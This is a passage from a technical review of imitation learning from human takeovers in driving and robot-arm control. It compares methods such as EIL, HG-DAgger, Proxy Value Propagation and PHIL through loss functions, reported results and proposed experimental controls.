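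EIL still performed better, most likely because the costs of those 14 steps were already rising as the car approached trouble. Labeling them unacceptable makes the learned boundary more cautious but does little harm to the ranking of plans, which is all the error measures. A learner with five weights and well-chosen features can evidently perform well despite many wrong labels of this kind.

### The test on the real car

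For the physical car, Spencer and colleagues report detailed figures for the right turn, which was the harder stretch because errors in the car's estimate of its position made it difficult to clear the corner. The human supervisor had trained to be very consistent and had instructions to take over to prevent collisions and to stop jerky steering.

The first two columns below show how many steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. The last two describe the policies after 24 rounds of 70 steps. Jerkiness is the summed rate of change of the steering angle, and clearance is the mean distance from obstacles.

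| Driver | Human steps | All steps | Jerkiness | Clearance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

On the car, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner than Expert Intervention Learning. Spencer and colleagues say it needed "slightly fewer samples", which is fair for the human steps, but it needed only half as many steps in total (8 rounds of 70 steps against 16). Its final policy also kept a little further from obstacles. Implicit feedback did not make the learner safe any faster, so the simulated result did not carry over to the car.

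EIL did produce smoother driving. Its jerkiness was 38 per cent lower than HG-DAgger's and 18 per cent higher than the human's, while HG-DAgger's was 90 per cent higher than the human's. The recorded paths show HG-DAgger weaving through the turn. Because the supervisor was told to take over when the steering was jerky, the smoother policy may well have needed fewer takeovers by the end, but Spencer and colleagues don't report how many it needed. Smoothness is useful but not enough by itself, because the smoothest policy in the table, the cloned one, never learned to get around the corner without hitting something.

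They attribute this to HG-DAgger training mostly on recoveries, which are jerky. EIL also learns from the uneventful driving in which the supervisor did not intervene, and from the swerves towards a wall just before a takeover.

This could happen through the linear score's weight on curvature. In a recovery, the person often picks a sharply curved plan over a straighter one. Copying that choice lowers the weight, so sharp steering is penalized less everywhere, including on stretches where no recovery is needed. Labelling a swerve unacceptable raises the weight again. Without such labels, only the example run and the calmer parts of the corrections counteract this drop.

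However, the test can't show whether EIL drove smoothly because of the unacceptable labels or whether any method that kept the ordinary driving in its training data would have been as smooth. Testing Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which simply copies that driving, would have helped to decide, as would testing EIL without the unacceptable labels.

The evidence is also thin. It comes from one car on one turn, with a supervisor who had practised being consistent, and the table gives one figure per method, with no measure of spread. If the supervisor had taken over at slightly different moments, the 8 and 16 rounds could easily have been 10 and 13, or 6 and 20. The smoothness finding is probably the safer of the two, because the gap is large and has a plausible mechanism.

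### EIL's scores in other tests

Later researchers have used EIL as a baseline, mostly in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads at random and fills them with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The learner receives 259 numbers, most of them distances to surrounding objects, and sets the steering and acceleration directly ten times a second. It then has to reach its destination on roads not used in training.

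EIL's worst result comes from *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), which also tested it on two simulated robot-arm tasks, wiping marks off a whiteboard and fitting a metal ring over a peg. The table shows the trained policies' success rates on their own, in per cent.

| Task | Supervisor | Training steps | EIL | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | people | 10,000 | 1 | 23 |
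| Driving | program | 10,000 | 11 | 33 |
| Wiping | program | 4,000 | 53 | 51 |
| Ring and peg | program | 200,000 | 25 | 29 |

In the driving test with people, EIL was barely better than behaviour cloning, which never reached the destination. A shortage of corrections can't be the reason, because the supervisors had to drive for 69 per cent of EIL's training steps, more than for any other interactive method and well above the 52 per cent for IWR. EIL's main goal is to avoid takeovers, so this is a worse result than its success rate. The trained car still covered 40 per cent of its route on average.

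The table has no row for HG-DAgger, so it compares EIL with a method that uses the learner's own steps differently, not with copying corrections alone. HG-DAgger's scores vary widely across other MetaDrive tests, so a single baseline figure can mean little. It succeeded in 4 per cent of test runs for Li and colleagues, 4.5 per cent in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) and 30 per cent in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). All three studies gave it 30,000 steps of recorded driving to start from.

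Yet in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, by Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), HG-DAgger reached a success rate of 61 per cent with 2,000 training steps in total. The supervisor was a trained program, which is probably easier to copy than a person, but that can't fully explain the result. The same three researchers cloned a program of about the same skill in both of their papers, and the success rate was 33 per cent with 2,000 steps in one and 12 per cent with 20,000 steps in the other.

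If one result can use ten times the data of another and have a third of the success, small differences between tables from different papers can be ignored. Comparisons within one table are more reliable, and there EIL does much worse in driving. That comparison still depends on whether the researchers' version of EIL matches the one Spencer and colleagues described.

### What the baseline may have been

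One research group ran most of these tests, and Peng and Zhou co-wrote nearly all the papers. Two of the group's earlier papers, which introduced Human-AI Copilot Optimization and Proxy Value Propagation, discuss EIL without testing it, and they describe it differently from each other.

Li and colleagues mistakenly list EIL among the methods that make no use of the learner's own driving and do nothing to reduce takeovers. EIL's bounds loss is meant to learn from that driving and to reduce takeovers. Peng, Mo and colleagues object that EIL optimises each step separately and ignores how one step affects the next, which is fair, since EIL drops Bellman consistency.

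Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) give the fullest account in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. They describe EIL as changing the scores of the actions that the supervisor interrupted and imitating the actions that the supervisor left alone. They warn that the window needs careful tuning, and that imitating unreliable actions one step at a time may let errors build up.

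The word "imitates" is inaccurate for EIL, which lets any number of actions in the same state count as acceptable, whereas imitation requires the accepted action to rank above all the others. Early in training, a supervisor allows a lot of clumsy driving that isn't bad enough to stop, and a learner that imitates has more of it to copy with every minute that passes without an intervention. If the EIL rows come from code written to this description, they are results for a different method.

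This can't explain everything, because IWR also imitates the accepted steps and did much better in the driving test. IWR samples human and robot steps equally, which may have protected it.

Other explanations fit the results to different degrees:

- **Inconsistent people.** EIL assumes a consistent supervisor, and it did improve when a program took over the job. But so did IWR, by the same 10 points. EIL trailed by 22 points in both cases, so human inconsistency doesn't account for the gap.
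- **Continuous actions.** EIL chooses the cheapest plan from a list, and MetaDrive has no list. Peng, Liu and Zhou, too, chose a different way of updating the policy because their robots' commands are continuous. But the robot-arm tasks also have continuous actions, six or seven numbers at a time, and EIL kept up with IWR there.
- **No look-ahead.** In MetaDrive, an action lasts a tenth of a second. A score for such a short action has to learn its consequences from 259 inputs, without the 15-step plans that gave the racing car its look-ahead.
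- **Early takeovers.** In the test with the 1 per cent result, takeovers came before the trouble and not after it.

Every 10 steps, a program predicted where the car would be a second later if it kept repeating its current action. If the prediction included a crash, a departure from the road or very slow driving, the simulated supervisor took over for the next 10 steps. It applied this rule to all the methods. People saw the prediction on the screen.

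This is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but it breaks EIL's assumption that the driving just before a takeover was unacceptable. The supervisor responds to bad driving in the forecast, which never happens. The steps just before the takeover belong to an earlier block that the supervisor had already checked and let through, so a window placed there labels acceptable driving as unacceptable. IWR copies those same steps, which is correct in this setting.

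The robot-arm results are at least compatible with this. In those experiments, the program took over when it forecast too little progress over the next 10 steps. An arm that is about to make no progress has often stalled already, so the steps before the takeover are more likely to be at fault.

Peng, Liu and Zhou's simulated test breaks a different assumption, that a takeover marks an unacceptable action. Their program took over whenever it had less than a 5 per cent chance of choosing the learner's action itself, so a takeover meant only that the action was unusual. The idea of an acceptable region then adds little to copying. EIL still made progress over 40,000 steps, but it completed the task less often than the researchers' proposed method.

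These results are weak evidence against EIL's loss and fairly good evidence that the method is fragile. Zhu and colleagues' results for EIL were similarly uneven. Their takeovers came too late and Cai and colleagues' came early, so a fixed window suits neither. A team that implements EIL with a neural network on a fast task, where takeovers come at a different time than the method assumes, may well find that copying works better.

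### A fairer test

None of these experiments changes only the use of implicit feedback. The racing car tests come closest, but each method in them collected its own data. A proper test would train every policy on the same recorded data.

Cai and colleagues used a similar approach in their robot-gated paper to compare rules for when a learner should ask for help. They trained every interactive method's policy with the same imitation loss, so that only the rule differed. They then took the expert actions collected under each rule, removed those from the shared warm-up, and trained new policies from scratch on the rest. This isolated the quality of the data. A test of EIL should instead keep the recordings and the takeover rule fixed and change the loss.

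Four versions would be enough, all with the same network, the same inputs and the same starting demonstrations:

1. Copy the corrections only, as HG-DAgger does.
2. Copy the corrections and the driving that the supervisor left alone.
3. Copy the corrections and add the bounds loss, as EIL does.
4. Do the same as EIL, but move each blame window to a random place in the learner's driving.

If the third version beats the first but not the second, the benefit comes from the ordinary driving in the data, and the constraints are unnecessary. If the third version doesn't beat the fourth, the timing of the takeovers contributed nothing, even if the policy looks good. Luo and colleagues used random takeovers as a similar control, but they changed the data as well as the labels.

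The recordings should come from several learners. If they all came from a learner trained with EIL, they would show the mistakes that EIL leaves behind but few of those that HG-DAgger leaves behind. The simplest approach would be to make the first recordings with a cloned policy and then add equal numbers of runs from each version.

EIL has a window, a weight $\lambda$ and preferably a margin to tune, while HG-DAgger has almost nothing. Each version should get the same number of attempts at finding good settings, judged on held-out runs. The researchers should publish the settings along with the code and, in particular, say what their version of EIL does with an accepted action.

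The test should measure takeovers and driving quality separately. EIL tries to reduce takeovers, so the test has to count them, with a supervisor who doesn't know which policy is driving. But a car can have few takeovers and still be useless. When Li and colleagues gave their learner a fixed penalty for each takeover, it learned to stay at its starting point. It had fewer crashes per run than the full version of their method, 0.42 against 0.79, but it never reached a destination. A second set of runs without a supervisor, in simulation or on a closed track, should therefore measure how often the car finishes, how long it takes, how often it crashes, how close it comes to obstacles and how smoothly it steers.

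The comparison also needs many test runs. If one policy needs a takeover in one run out of five and another in one out of ten, it takes about 200 runs of each to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Cai and colleagues used 50 for each trained policy. Training adds variation too. IWR's success rate in their driving tests had a standard deviation of 10 or 11 percentage points, so every version needs several training runs, and preferably several supervisors.

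A comparison on fixed recordings cannot show whether EIL also helps the learner collect more varied data. A learner that drives further before each takeover meets new situations, while one that keeps failing at the same corner keeps recording that corner. After the comparison on shared data, each version should therefore train for several more rounds on its own driving, with the same limit on the supervisor's time. If EIL does better only at this stage, its benefit lies in the data it collects. If it leads on the shared recordings and then loses its lead, the other methods have caught up by training on more corrections.

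## Pairing the rejected action with the correction

EIL's bounds loss needs a threshold, and it needs a window to decide which steps belong above it. A takeover also provides a comparison that needs neither. Just as the supervisor takes control, the learner is about to do one thing and the supervisor does another, in the same state. If $a_L$ is the action the learner proposed and $a_H$ is the supervisor's, the constraint is

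$$Q_\theta(s,a_H) < Q_\theta(s,a_L).$$

EIL's imitation loss already includes this constraint, as one of 63 for each correction step on the test car. Alone, it is much weaker than the full set, because the supervisor's action need only be better than the one the learner was about to take, not the best available. The constraint suits continuous actions because the program doesn't have to sample alternatives. It also rules out the rejected action in that state, which EIL's threshold alone does not guarantee.

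But a pair exists only where the supervisor took over. In the decision tree with two choices, a pair collected at $s_1$ compares two actions at $s_1$ and doesn't correct the mistake at $s_0$. Methods that learn from pairs need another way to correct the steps before a takeover, and they differ most in how they do this.

### The logistic loss

Most of these methods replace the hinge with a logistic loss, which comes from a model of noisy choice. Let $d$ be the amount by which the human's action scores better than the learner's. For a cost, $d = Q_\theta(s,a_L) - Q_\theta(s,a_H)$. For a policy that outputs probabilities, $d = \log \pi_\theta(a_H \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a_L \mid s)$. The model assumes that the supervisor prefers $a_H$ with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ sets how sharply the preference depends on the scores. Making the recorded preferences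 as probable as possible means minimising

$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(\beta d) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta d}\big).$$

The table compares this loss at $\beta = 1$ with a hinge loss on the same pair. The last column shows how strongly the logistic loss pushes the two scores apart.

| $d$ | Hinge, no margin | Hinge, margin 1 | Logistic | Logistic push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
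| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The logistic loss is 0.69 at a tie and its gradient there is not zero, so setting all the weights to zero no longer gives zero loss. The losses also differ when pairs conflict. Suppose the human's action is the better one in 70 per cent of similar pairs and the worse one in the rest. The hinge without a margin is lowest at $d = 0$, where the learner prefers neither action. The hinge with a margin of 1 is lowest at $d = 1$, just as if all the pairs had agreed. The logistic loss is lowest at $d = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, which corresponds to a 70 per cent probability that the human's action is better.

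The logistic loss never reaches zero, though, so training keeps widening the gap between the two scores after their order is right. This can be harmful when the scores are a policy's probabilities, because the loss depends only on their ratio. Suppose the policy gives the human's action a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, for a loss of 0.41. If training lowers these to 0.02 and 0.001, the loss falls to 0.05, but the policy is now ten times less likely to do what the human did. The probability taken from both actions goes to others that nobody has shown or judged. A hinge loss allows the same thing until the margin is met.

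The usual remedy is to add an imitation loss. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) first trains a driving policy to imitate a simulated expert's takeovers, then applies a pair loss. This loss is logistic with a margin $m$, $-\log\sigma(\beta d - m)$, which pushes the policy to prefer the correction clearly rather than slightly.

### Fixed targets, spread by value updates

Proxy Value Propagation, which dates from 2023, is the oldest of the four main methods here. While the person holds the takeover button, the program records two actions at every step, the one the person performs and the one the learner would have performed. Training then fits a value $V(s,a)$, where higher is better, to fixed targets of $+1$ and $-1$:

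$$\big(V(s,a_H) - 1\big)^2 + \big(V(s,a_L) + 1\big)^2.$$

A second loss applies to every executed step, including those where the person did not intervene. It pulls $V(s,a)$ towards $\gamma \max_{a'} V(s',a')$, which is the usual reinforcement learning update without the reward term. The policy learns to choose actions with high values. Half of each training batch comes from steps under human control.

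Multiplying out the squares shows how this relates to a ranking loss:

$$2\big(V(s,a_L) - V(s,a_H)\big) + V(s,a_H)^2 + V(s,a_L)^2 + 2.$$

The first term pushes the two values apart without limit, and the squares limit how far they go. When Peng and colleagues tested the method without the squares in the driving simulator CARLA, the success rate fell from 73 to 27 per cent. The value updates matter at least as much, since removing them cut success in MetaDrive from 86 to 22 per cent. Peng and colleagues report no spread for the ablated versions, so they probably trained each one only once, but these drops are large.

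Peng and colleagues explain why it does not work to use the seemingly simpler rewards of $+1$ for each human action and $-1$ for each rejected one. A value update needs the state that an action led to, and the rejected action was never executed, so only the $+1$ rewards are usable. In their preliminary test, the learner discovered that driving badly made the person take over, and that takeovers earned reward. At a discount of 0.99, a long takeover would be worth up to 100. Fixed targets avoid this build-up because the label is never more than 1, and they can mark an action as bad without it being executed.

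But some of the problem remains. Suppose the learner in the decision tree always goes left at $s_0$, then proposes going right at $s_1$, where the supervisor takes over and goes left. The supervisor's action gets a value of 1, so the value update gives the mistaken step into $s_1$ a value of $\gamma$, nearly the maximum. Teegavarapu and colleagues saw this with their bonus for human control. It probably matters less in Peng and colleagues' tests because the person drove for 37 per cent of the MetaDrive steps, so a lot of ordinary good driving also had high values.

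Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, address this inherited value directly. Their method, PACT, trains robot arms with a reward for finishing the task, so a run that the human rescued passes credit back to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. PACT measures how badly the current values violate the pair at the takeover,

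$$g = \max\big(0,\; V(s,a_L) - V(s,a_H)\big),$$

and subtracts this hinge from the value targets of the faulty steps before it. The last faulty step loses all of $g$ and earlier ones lose less. Instead of using a fixed window, PACT finds these steps with a model that estimates how much of the task is complete, and looks for places where the estimate drops.

The hinge has no margin, so the penalty disappears once the values rank the two actions correctly. The steps before the takeover can then regain the credit they had lost. PACT also moves the policy itself towards the human's action and away from the rejected one, using distances between actions instead of log-probabilities. With log-probabilities, gradients become unstable when a policy outputs a bell curve over actions and training narrows that curve. At a standard deviation of 0.1, an action 0.1 from the centre has a log-probability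 0.5 lower than the centre's. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference is 50.

On five real-robot tasks, PACT succeeded in 82.5 per cent of trials on average, against 58 per cent for the reinforcement learning system it extends. The person also had to control the robot for only 32 per cent of training steps, instead of 47. PACT changes both the value targets and the policy loss, so this comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

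### Marking steps that have no partner

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, use takeovers to fine-tune a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained model that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. They argue that pairs of actions from the same situation are hard to collect because a robot can't return to a situation and try something else. This difficulty applies to the steps before a takeover, where the person took no action to compare with the robot's. During a takeover, however, a program can compute the policy's action without executing it, as Proxy Value Propagation does, and compare it with the person's.

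Action preference optimization therefore drops the pairs. It marks the $K = 10$ steps before each takeover as undesirable and all other steps as desirable, including demonstrations and corrections. For each step it then compares the policy with a frozen copy from the start of the round:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Training maximises $\lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z_0)$ for desirable steps and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r)$ for undesirable ones. The term $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the copy overall, and training measures each action's change in likelihood relative to it.

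Suppose the copy gives an undesirable action a probability of 0.5 and $z_0$ is 0. Ignoring its weight, the second expression starts at 0.5, rises to 0.83 when the policy lowers the action's probability to 0.1, and reaches 0.98 at 0.01. Lowering the probability further adds little, so the damage from a wrong label is limited. This is useful because a fixed window of 10 steps will contain some wrong labels.

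This kind of VLA outputs each action as tokens that stand for small ranges of movement. Neighbouring tokens mean almost the same movement, but a loss on token probabilities treats them as entirely different. To account for this, Xia and colleagues set the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ by converting the policy's output back into a movement and measuring its distance from the recorded one. Desirable steps get more weight when the policy is far from reproducing them, and undesirable steps get more when it would still do nearly the same thing.

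Using 50 runs with takeovers for each of four simulated tasks, the method raised the average success rate from 40.5 to 48 per cent. Imitating the data gave 39 per cent, and the weighted imitation of Sirius gave 39.5. A true pair loss with artificial negatives, made by adding random noise to the policy's actions, gave only 37, so artificial mistakes evidently could not replace the robot's own. On a real insertion task, the method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 13 each for the starting policy and imitation.

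These results don't isolate the effect of the undesirable labels, because the loss also keeps the policy close to its starting point, which the imitation baselines did not do. That difference seems to matter a lot. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned on altered versions of three tasks and then tested on the originals, imitation dropped from 39 to 31 per cent while their method rose to 45, so some of the method's advantage may come from forgetting less.

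### Copying a pair to predicted states

Predictive Preference Learning applies each human correction to the current state and to the states predicted to follow without it. At each step under human control, the program computes the learner's action $a_L$ and predicts the next $L$ states the car would pass through if it kept repeating that action. For the current state and each predicted one, it stores a pair that ranks the human's action $a_H$ above $a_L$. With $L = 4$, every human step yields five pairs. Training minimises the logistic loss on the pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, plus a standard imitation loss on the states in which the person acted.

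This gives the learner information about dangerous states that the supervisor's early takeover prevented it from reaching. But the supervisor never chose an action in those states. Suppose the learner is heading straight for a stationary car and the supervisor steers gently to the left. Four steps later, at ten steps a second, the learner would be closer to the car and would need to steer harder. The gentle turn would no longer be the right action, but it would still be better than going straight. After a few more steps, even that comparison might no longer hold.

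Cai and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall. If $\pi_H$ is the human's policy and $\pi$ the learner's,

$$J(\pi_H) - J(\pi) \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\,\big(2\,\delta_{\text{dist}} + \sqrt{E}\,\big), \qquad E = \frac{\beta M^2}{8} + \frac{\epsilon}{2\beta} + 2\Big(M + \frac{\log 2}{\beta}\Big)\delta_{\text{pref}}.$$

- $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the distance between the states the learner visits when it drives alone and the states in the stored pairs.
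- $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the distance between the stored pairs and those one would get by asking the human and the learner for an action in each predicted state.
- $\epsilon$ is how much higher the learner's pair loss is than the human policy's.
- $U$ limits how much the values of two actions can differ in one state, and $M$ does the same for their log-probabilities.

Both distances range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A larger $L$ should reduce $\delta_{\text{dist}}$, because the pairs cover more of the places the learner would go, but increase $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, because the copied action fits those places less well. The best $L$ is therefore an intermediate value.

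The theorem explains the trade-off but doesn't determine which $L$ to use. The shortfall cannot exceed $U/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is useless once $2\,\delta_{\text{dist}} + \sqrt{E}$ exceeds 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, that happens when $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ reaches about 0.07, even if every other error is zero. There is also a formal problem when states and actions are continuous, because a finite list of recorded points has no overlap with a continuous distribution. Both distances are then at their maximum of 1, however good the data are.

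As expected, success in MetaDrive rose as $L$ increased from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. An $L$ of 4 also worked for the whiteboard task, and Cai and colleagues used 6 for the ring and peg. The predictions don't have to be very accurate. Replacing the simulator's forecast with a simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary reduced success only from 81 to 78 per cent.

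Their ablations give the clearest evidence about the rejected action. All the versions below trained for 10,000 steps in MetaDrive with a program as supervisor. EIL reached 11 per cent in the same setting.

| Training signal | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation and pairs | 81 |
| Imitation only | 42 |
| Pairs only | 4 |
| Imitating the corrections copied to predicted states | 36 |
| Imitation and pairs, random action as the preferred one | 45 |
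| Imitation and pairs, random action as the rejected one | 38 |

Adding the pairs to imitation nearly doubled the success rate, but the pairs were almost useless without imitation, as expected when the loss depends only on a ratio. Cai and colleagues likewise say that imitation keeps the policy from straying too far from the demonstrations. Without imitation, the method also needed the supervisor for 5,800 steps, compared with 1,800 for the full method.

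The fourth row shows why preferring $a_H$ to $a_L$ works better than imitating $a_H$. Imitation assumes that $a_H$ is the right action in a predicted state, which is often false, whereas the preference assumes only that it is better than $a_L$. The last two rows show that the benefit depends on having both real actions, since having only the one to avoid or only the one to prefer helped little or not at all.

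Cai and colleagues also tried other losses on the same kind of pair. SLiC-HF, which applies a hinge with a margin to the log-probabilities, gave 32 per cent. IPO, which moves the difference between the log-probabilities towards a fixed target, gave 35 per cent. DPO, a logistic loss like the original, matched its 80 per cent but needed a reference policy cloned from 10,000 demonstration steps. SLiC-HF and IPO both stop widening the gap between the log-probabilities once it reaches a set size. Their low scores may reflect a poor choice of that size more than a flaw in the hinge, since the right margin depends on the scale of the log-probabilities.

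### Querying the policy during the takeover

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, collect pairs on a real robot arm without predicting any states. Their method, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), is for policies that output a plan of 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement, and make a new plan every 10 steps. A headset shows the operator the current plan, drawn in the space around the robot, and the operator takes over if the plan looks wrong. During the takeover, the policy keeps making plans on the same schedule and the headset keeps showing them, but the robot follows the operator.

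Suppose the operator takes over at step 100 and lets go at step 135. The policy makes plans at steps 100, 110, 120 and 130. The operator lets go while looking at the last plan, so PHIL treats it as accepted and doesn't use it as a negative. PHIL pairs each of the other three with the 30 actions the robot performed from the same step. The pair from step 120 covers steps 120 to 149, so its preferred half includes 15 actions that the policy chose after it regained control.

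One of the two policies tested was a diffusion policy, which generates a plan by gradually removing noise and doesn't readily provide a probability for it. PHIL uses the policy's own training error instead. If $\ell_\theta(A)$ is that error for a plan $A$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(A_L) - \ell_\theta(A_H)]\big),$$

so the policy should fit the executed actions better than the rejected plan. A separate imitation loss covers the original demonstrations.

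Averaged over tasks and amounts of training data, PHIL succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with the diffusion policy, and HG-DAgger in 44 per cent. With a pretrained VLA, PHIL succeeded in 77 per cent and HG-DAgger in 58. But PHIL learned from takeovers with the preview, while HG-DAgger learned from ordinary takeovers, in which the operator reacted to what the robot was doing. Jiang and colleagues separated the effect of the takeover type from that of the learning method in another experiment with the diffusion policy. Each version trained on five recordings with takeovers, and the mixed set combined two previewed recordings with three ordinary ones. The figures are success rates in per cent.

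| Takeovers | Loss | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting policy | 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Previewed | Imitation | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Previewed | PHIL | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
| Ordinary | Imitation | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| Ordinary | PHIL | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Mixed | Imitation | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
| Mixed | PHIL | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

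With previewed takeovers, PHIL's loss clearly helped on the towel and carrot tasks, hardly helped on the lemon task and made no difference on the banana task. PHIL's loss and the imitation loss used the same corrections, so the rejected plans must account for the difference. With ordinary takeovers, the kind available for most robots, PHIL did no better than imitation on any task and worse on three. With mixed data it did far worse, and fell below the starting policy on three of the four tasks.

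Each figure comes from 25 trials, so a single trial changes it by 4 percentage points. The largest gain for PHIL's loss on the same data, 17 successes against 10 on the towel task, has a p-value of about 0.09. Over all four tasks, the difference is 54 successes against 40 in 100 trials, with a p-value of about 0.07. The six-point deficit with ordinary takeovers could easily be chance, but the mixed result, 12 against 52, is too large for that. The best-supported difference between the losses in this table is therefore evidence against using pairs. Plain imitation of mixed data also did almost as well as PHIL at its best, with only two previewed recordings instead of five.

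### Why ordinary takeovers may make poor pairs

An ordinary takeover often begins after something has gone wrong, so the preferred actions begin by undoing it. For example, the operator might open the gripper and back away from a badly held towel. The pair then trains the policy to prefer backing away to carrying on, and the policy may back away even when it should carry on. In 120 successful runs per type of data, Jiang and colleagues counted 214 such unnecessary recoveries by policies that imitated ordinary takeovers and 21 by policies that imitated previewed takeovers. PHIL's policies showed the same tendency.

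This makes ordinary corrections worse data for any method, so it doesn't explain why they did more harm to training with PHIL's loss than to imitation. One likely reason is that PHIL trains only on the difference between how well the policy fits the corrections and how well it fits the rejected plans. The policy can increase that difference by fitting the rejected plans worse, without fitting the corrections any better. In mixed data, a movement marked as preferred in one recording may also resemble one marked as rejected in another. Neither reason clearly explains why the mixture did so much worse than either kind of data alone, and the training run may also have been badly tuned. Adding an imitation loss on the corrections, as Predictive Preference Learning does, would test the first explanation.

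The length of the plans may matter too. If the robot had been in control, it would have followed only the first 10 of its 30 planned actions before planning again, so it would probably have revised the other 20. The operator, however, could react throughout the 1.5 seconds.

Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PreferenceFlow*, compared only the first 10 actions, which take a third of a second on their robot, and got a better result from takeovers without a preview. They trained a separate network to score human actions above the policy's own, then used its gradient to adjust each plan while a frozen policy generated it. On four tasks that involved plugging in connectors, with 50 takeover recordings and 50 test trials each, the method succeeded in 90.5 per cent of trials, compared with 84.5 per cent for imitating the takeovers and 69 per cent for the frozen policy alone.

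The pair loss was again not enough on its own. It made the robot unstable, and when Tang and colleagues weakened the nudges enough to run it safely, it did no better than the frozen policy. The full method also limits the size of the gradient and trains it to be near zero around demonstrated actions, where the policy needs no correction. The pairs were still informative, because randomly reversing some of them reduced success to 63.5 per cent.

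In another test by Tang and colleagues, success fell from 90.5 to 77 per cent when the scoring network was given information about how the actions in a plan followed each other. They suspect that the network had learned to recognise the style of human control, such as its rhythm, instead of what made the correction better. This is a risk for any method that compares people with robots, because a policy can score well by moving like a person without doing the task any better.

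### The driving the supervisor left alone

EIL treats driving without a takeover as acceptable, but most methods based on pairs don't assume this. Predictive Preference Learning and PreferenceFlow store nothing from steps without a takeover, in PreferenceFlow's case because it relies on demonstrations to show where no correction is needed. PHIL uses these steps only when they follow a takeover closely enough to fall within the preferred half of a pair.

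Proxy Value Propagation keeps the steps but doesn't label them. Their values come from the states they lead to, so the learner mainly learns from them how actions lead from one state to the next. In CARLA, discarding them reduced success from 73 to 33 per cent. That doesn't show that the supervisor approved of a step whenever they didn't intervene, because the same steps would help the value updates even if nobody had been watching.

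Action preference optimization comes closest to EIL because it labels the accepted steps desirable, just like demonstrations. But it gives a desirable step little weight if the policy already reproduces it, and at the start of a round the policy reproduces most of what it has just done. The accepted steps gain weight only if training moves the policy away from them, so they serve more to keep the policy from forgetting them than to teach it.

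Pairs can also use the timing of a takeover. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) compares moments instead of actions. In one version, every step before a takeover should have a higher value than the step after it, which requires neither a threshold nor a window. Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm. The learned values predicted the time left until the takeover with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for values learned by comparing the correction with the robot's planned motion. The comparison with the planned motion was better at revealing where the person wanted the robot to go.

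Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy with these values, which rest on the strong assumption that the value falls at every step. That would mean the robot's behaviour gets worse from the start, even during the long stretch that the supervisor was content to watch. A version in which the value rises and then falls seems more realistic but predicted takeovers less well, with an error of 1.11 seconds. Because all 876 recordings end in a takeover, a value that simply falls with time could predict one fairly well. Recordings without a takeover would help show whether the learned value tracks the robot's behaviour or only elapsed time.

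## Limiting the policy to a region around the correction

Suppose the best next movement for a robot arm is 4 centimetres to the right and 1 centimetre up. The arm is about to stay where it is, so the supervisor takes over and moves it 4 centimetres to the right but not up. A policy that copies this correction will leave the arm 1 centimetre too low. A pair loss only requires the policy to prefer the correction to staying still, and the correction was better. But the loss doesn't constrain any other movement, so the policy could still move the arm 10 centimetres to the right or 3 to the left.

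If the policy is simple, random errors in the corrections tend to average out over many similar ones. *Beyond Behavior Cloning* (2025) warns that more expressive models can overfit to these errors instead, and that a systematic error, such as always moving too low, doesn't average out for any model. The paper's method, CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), uses each correction to define a region that should contain good actions, then trains the policy to choose from that region.

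### The region from one correction

For a full takeover, the region is a ball around the human's action. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, give its definition as

$$\mathcal{A}(a_L, a_H) = \{a : \|a - a_H\| \le r\,\|a_H - a_L\|\},$$

where $a_L$ is the learner's action, $a_H$ is the human's, and $r$ is a setting between 0 and 1. A large correction therefore gets a large ball. At $r = 0$ the ball shrinks to the human's action and the method becomes ordinary copying. At $r = 1$ it just reaches the rejected action.

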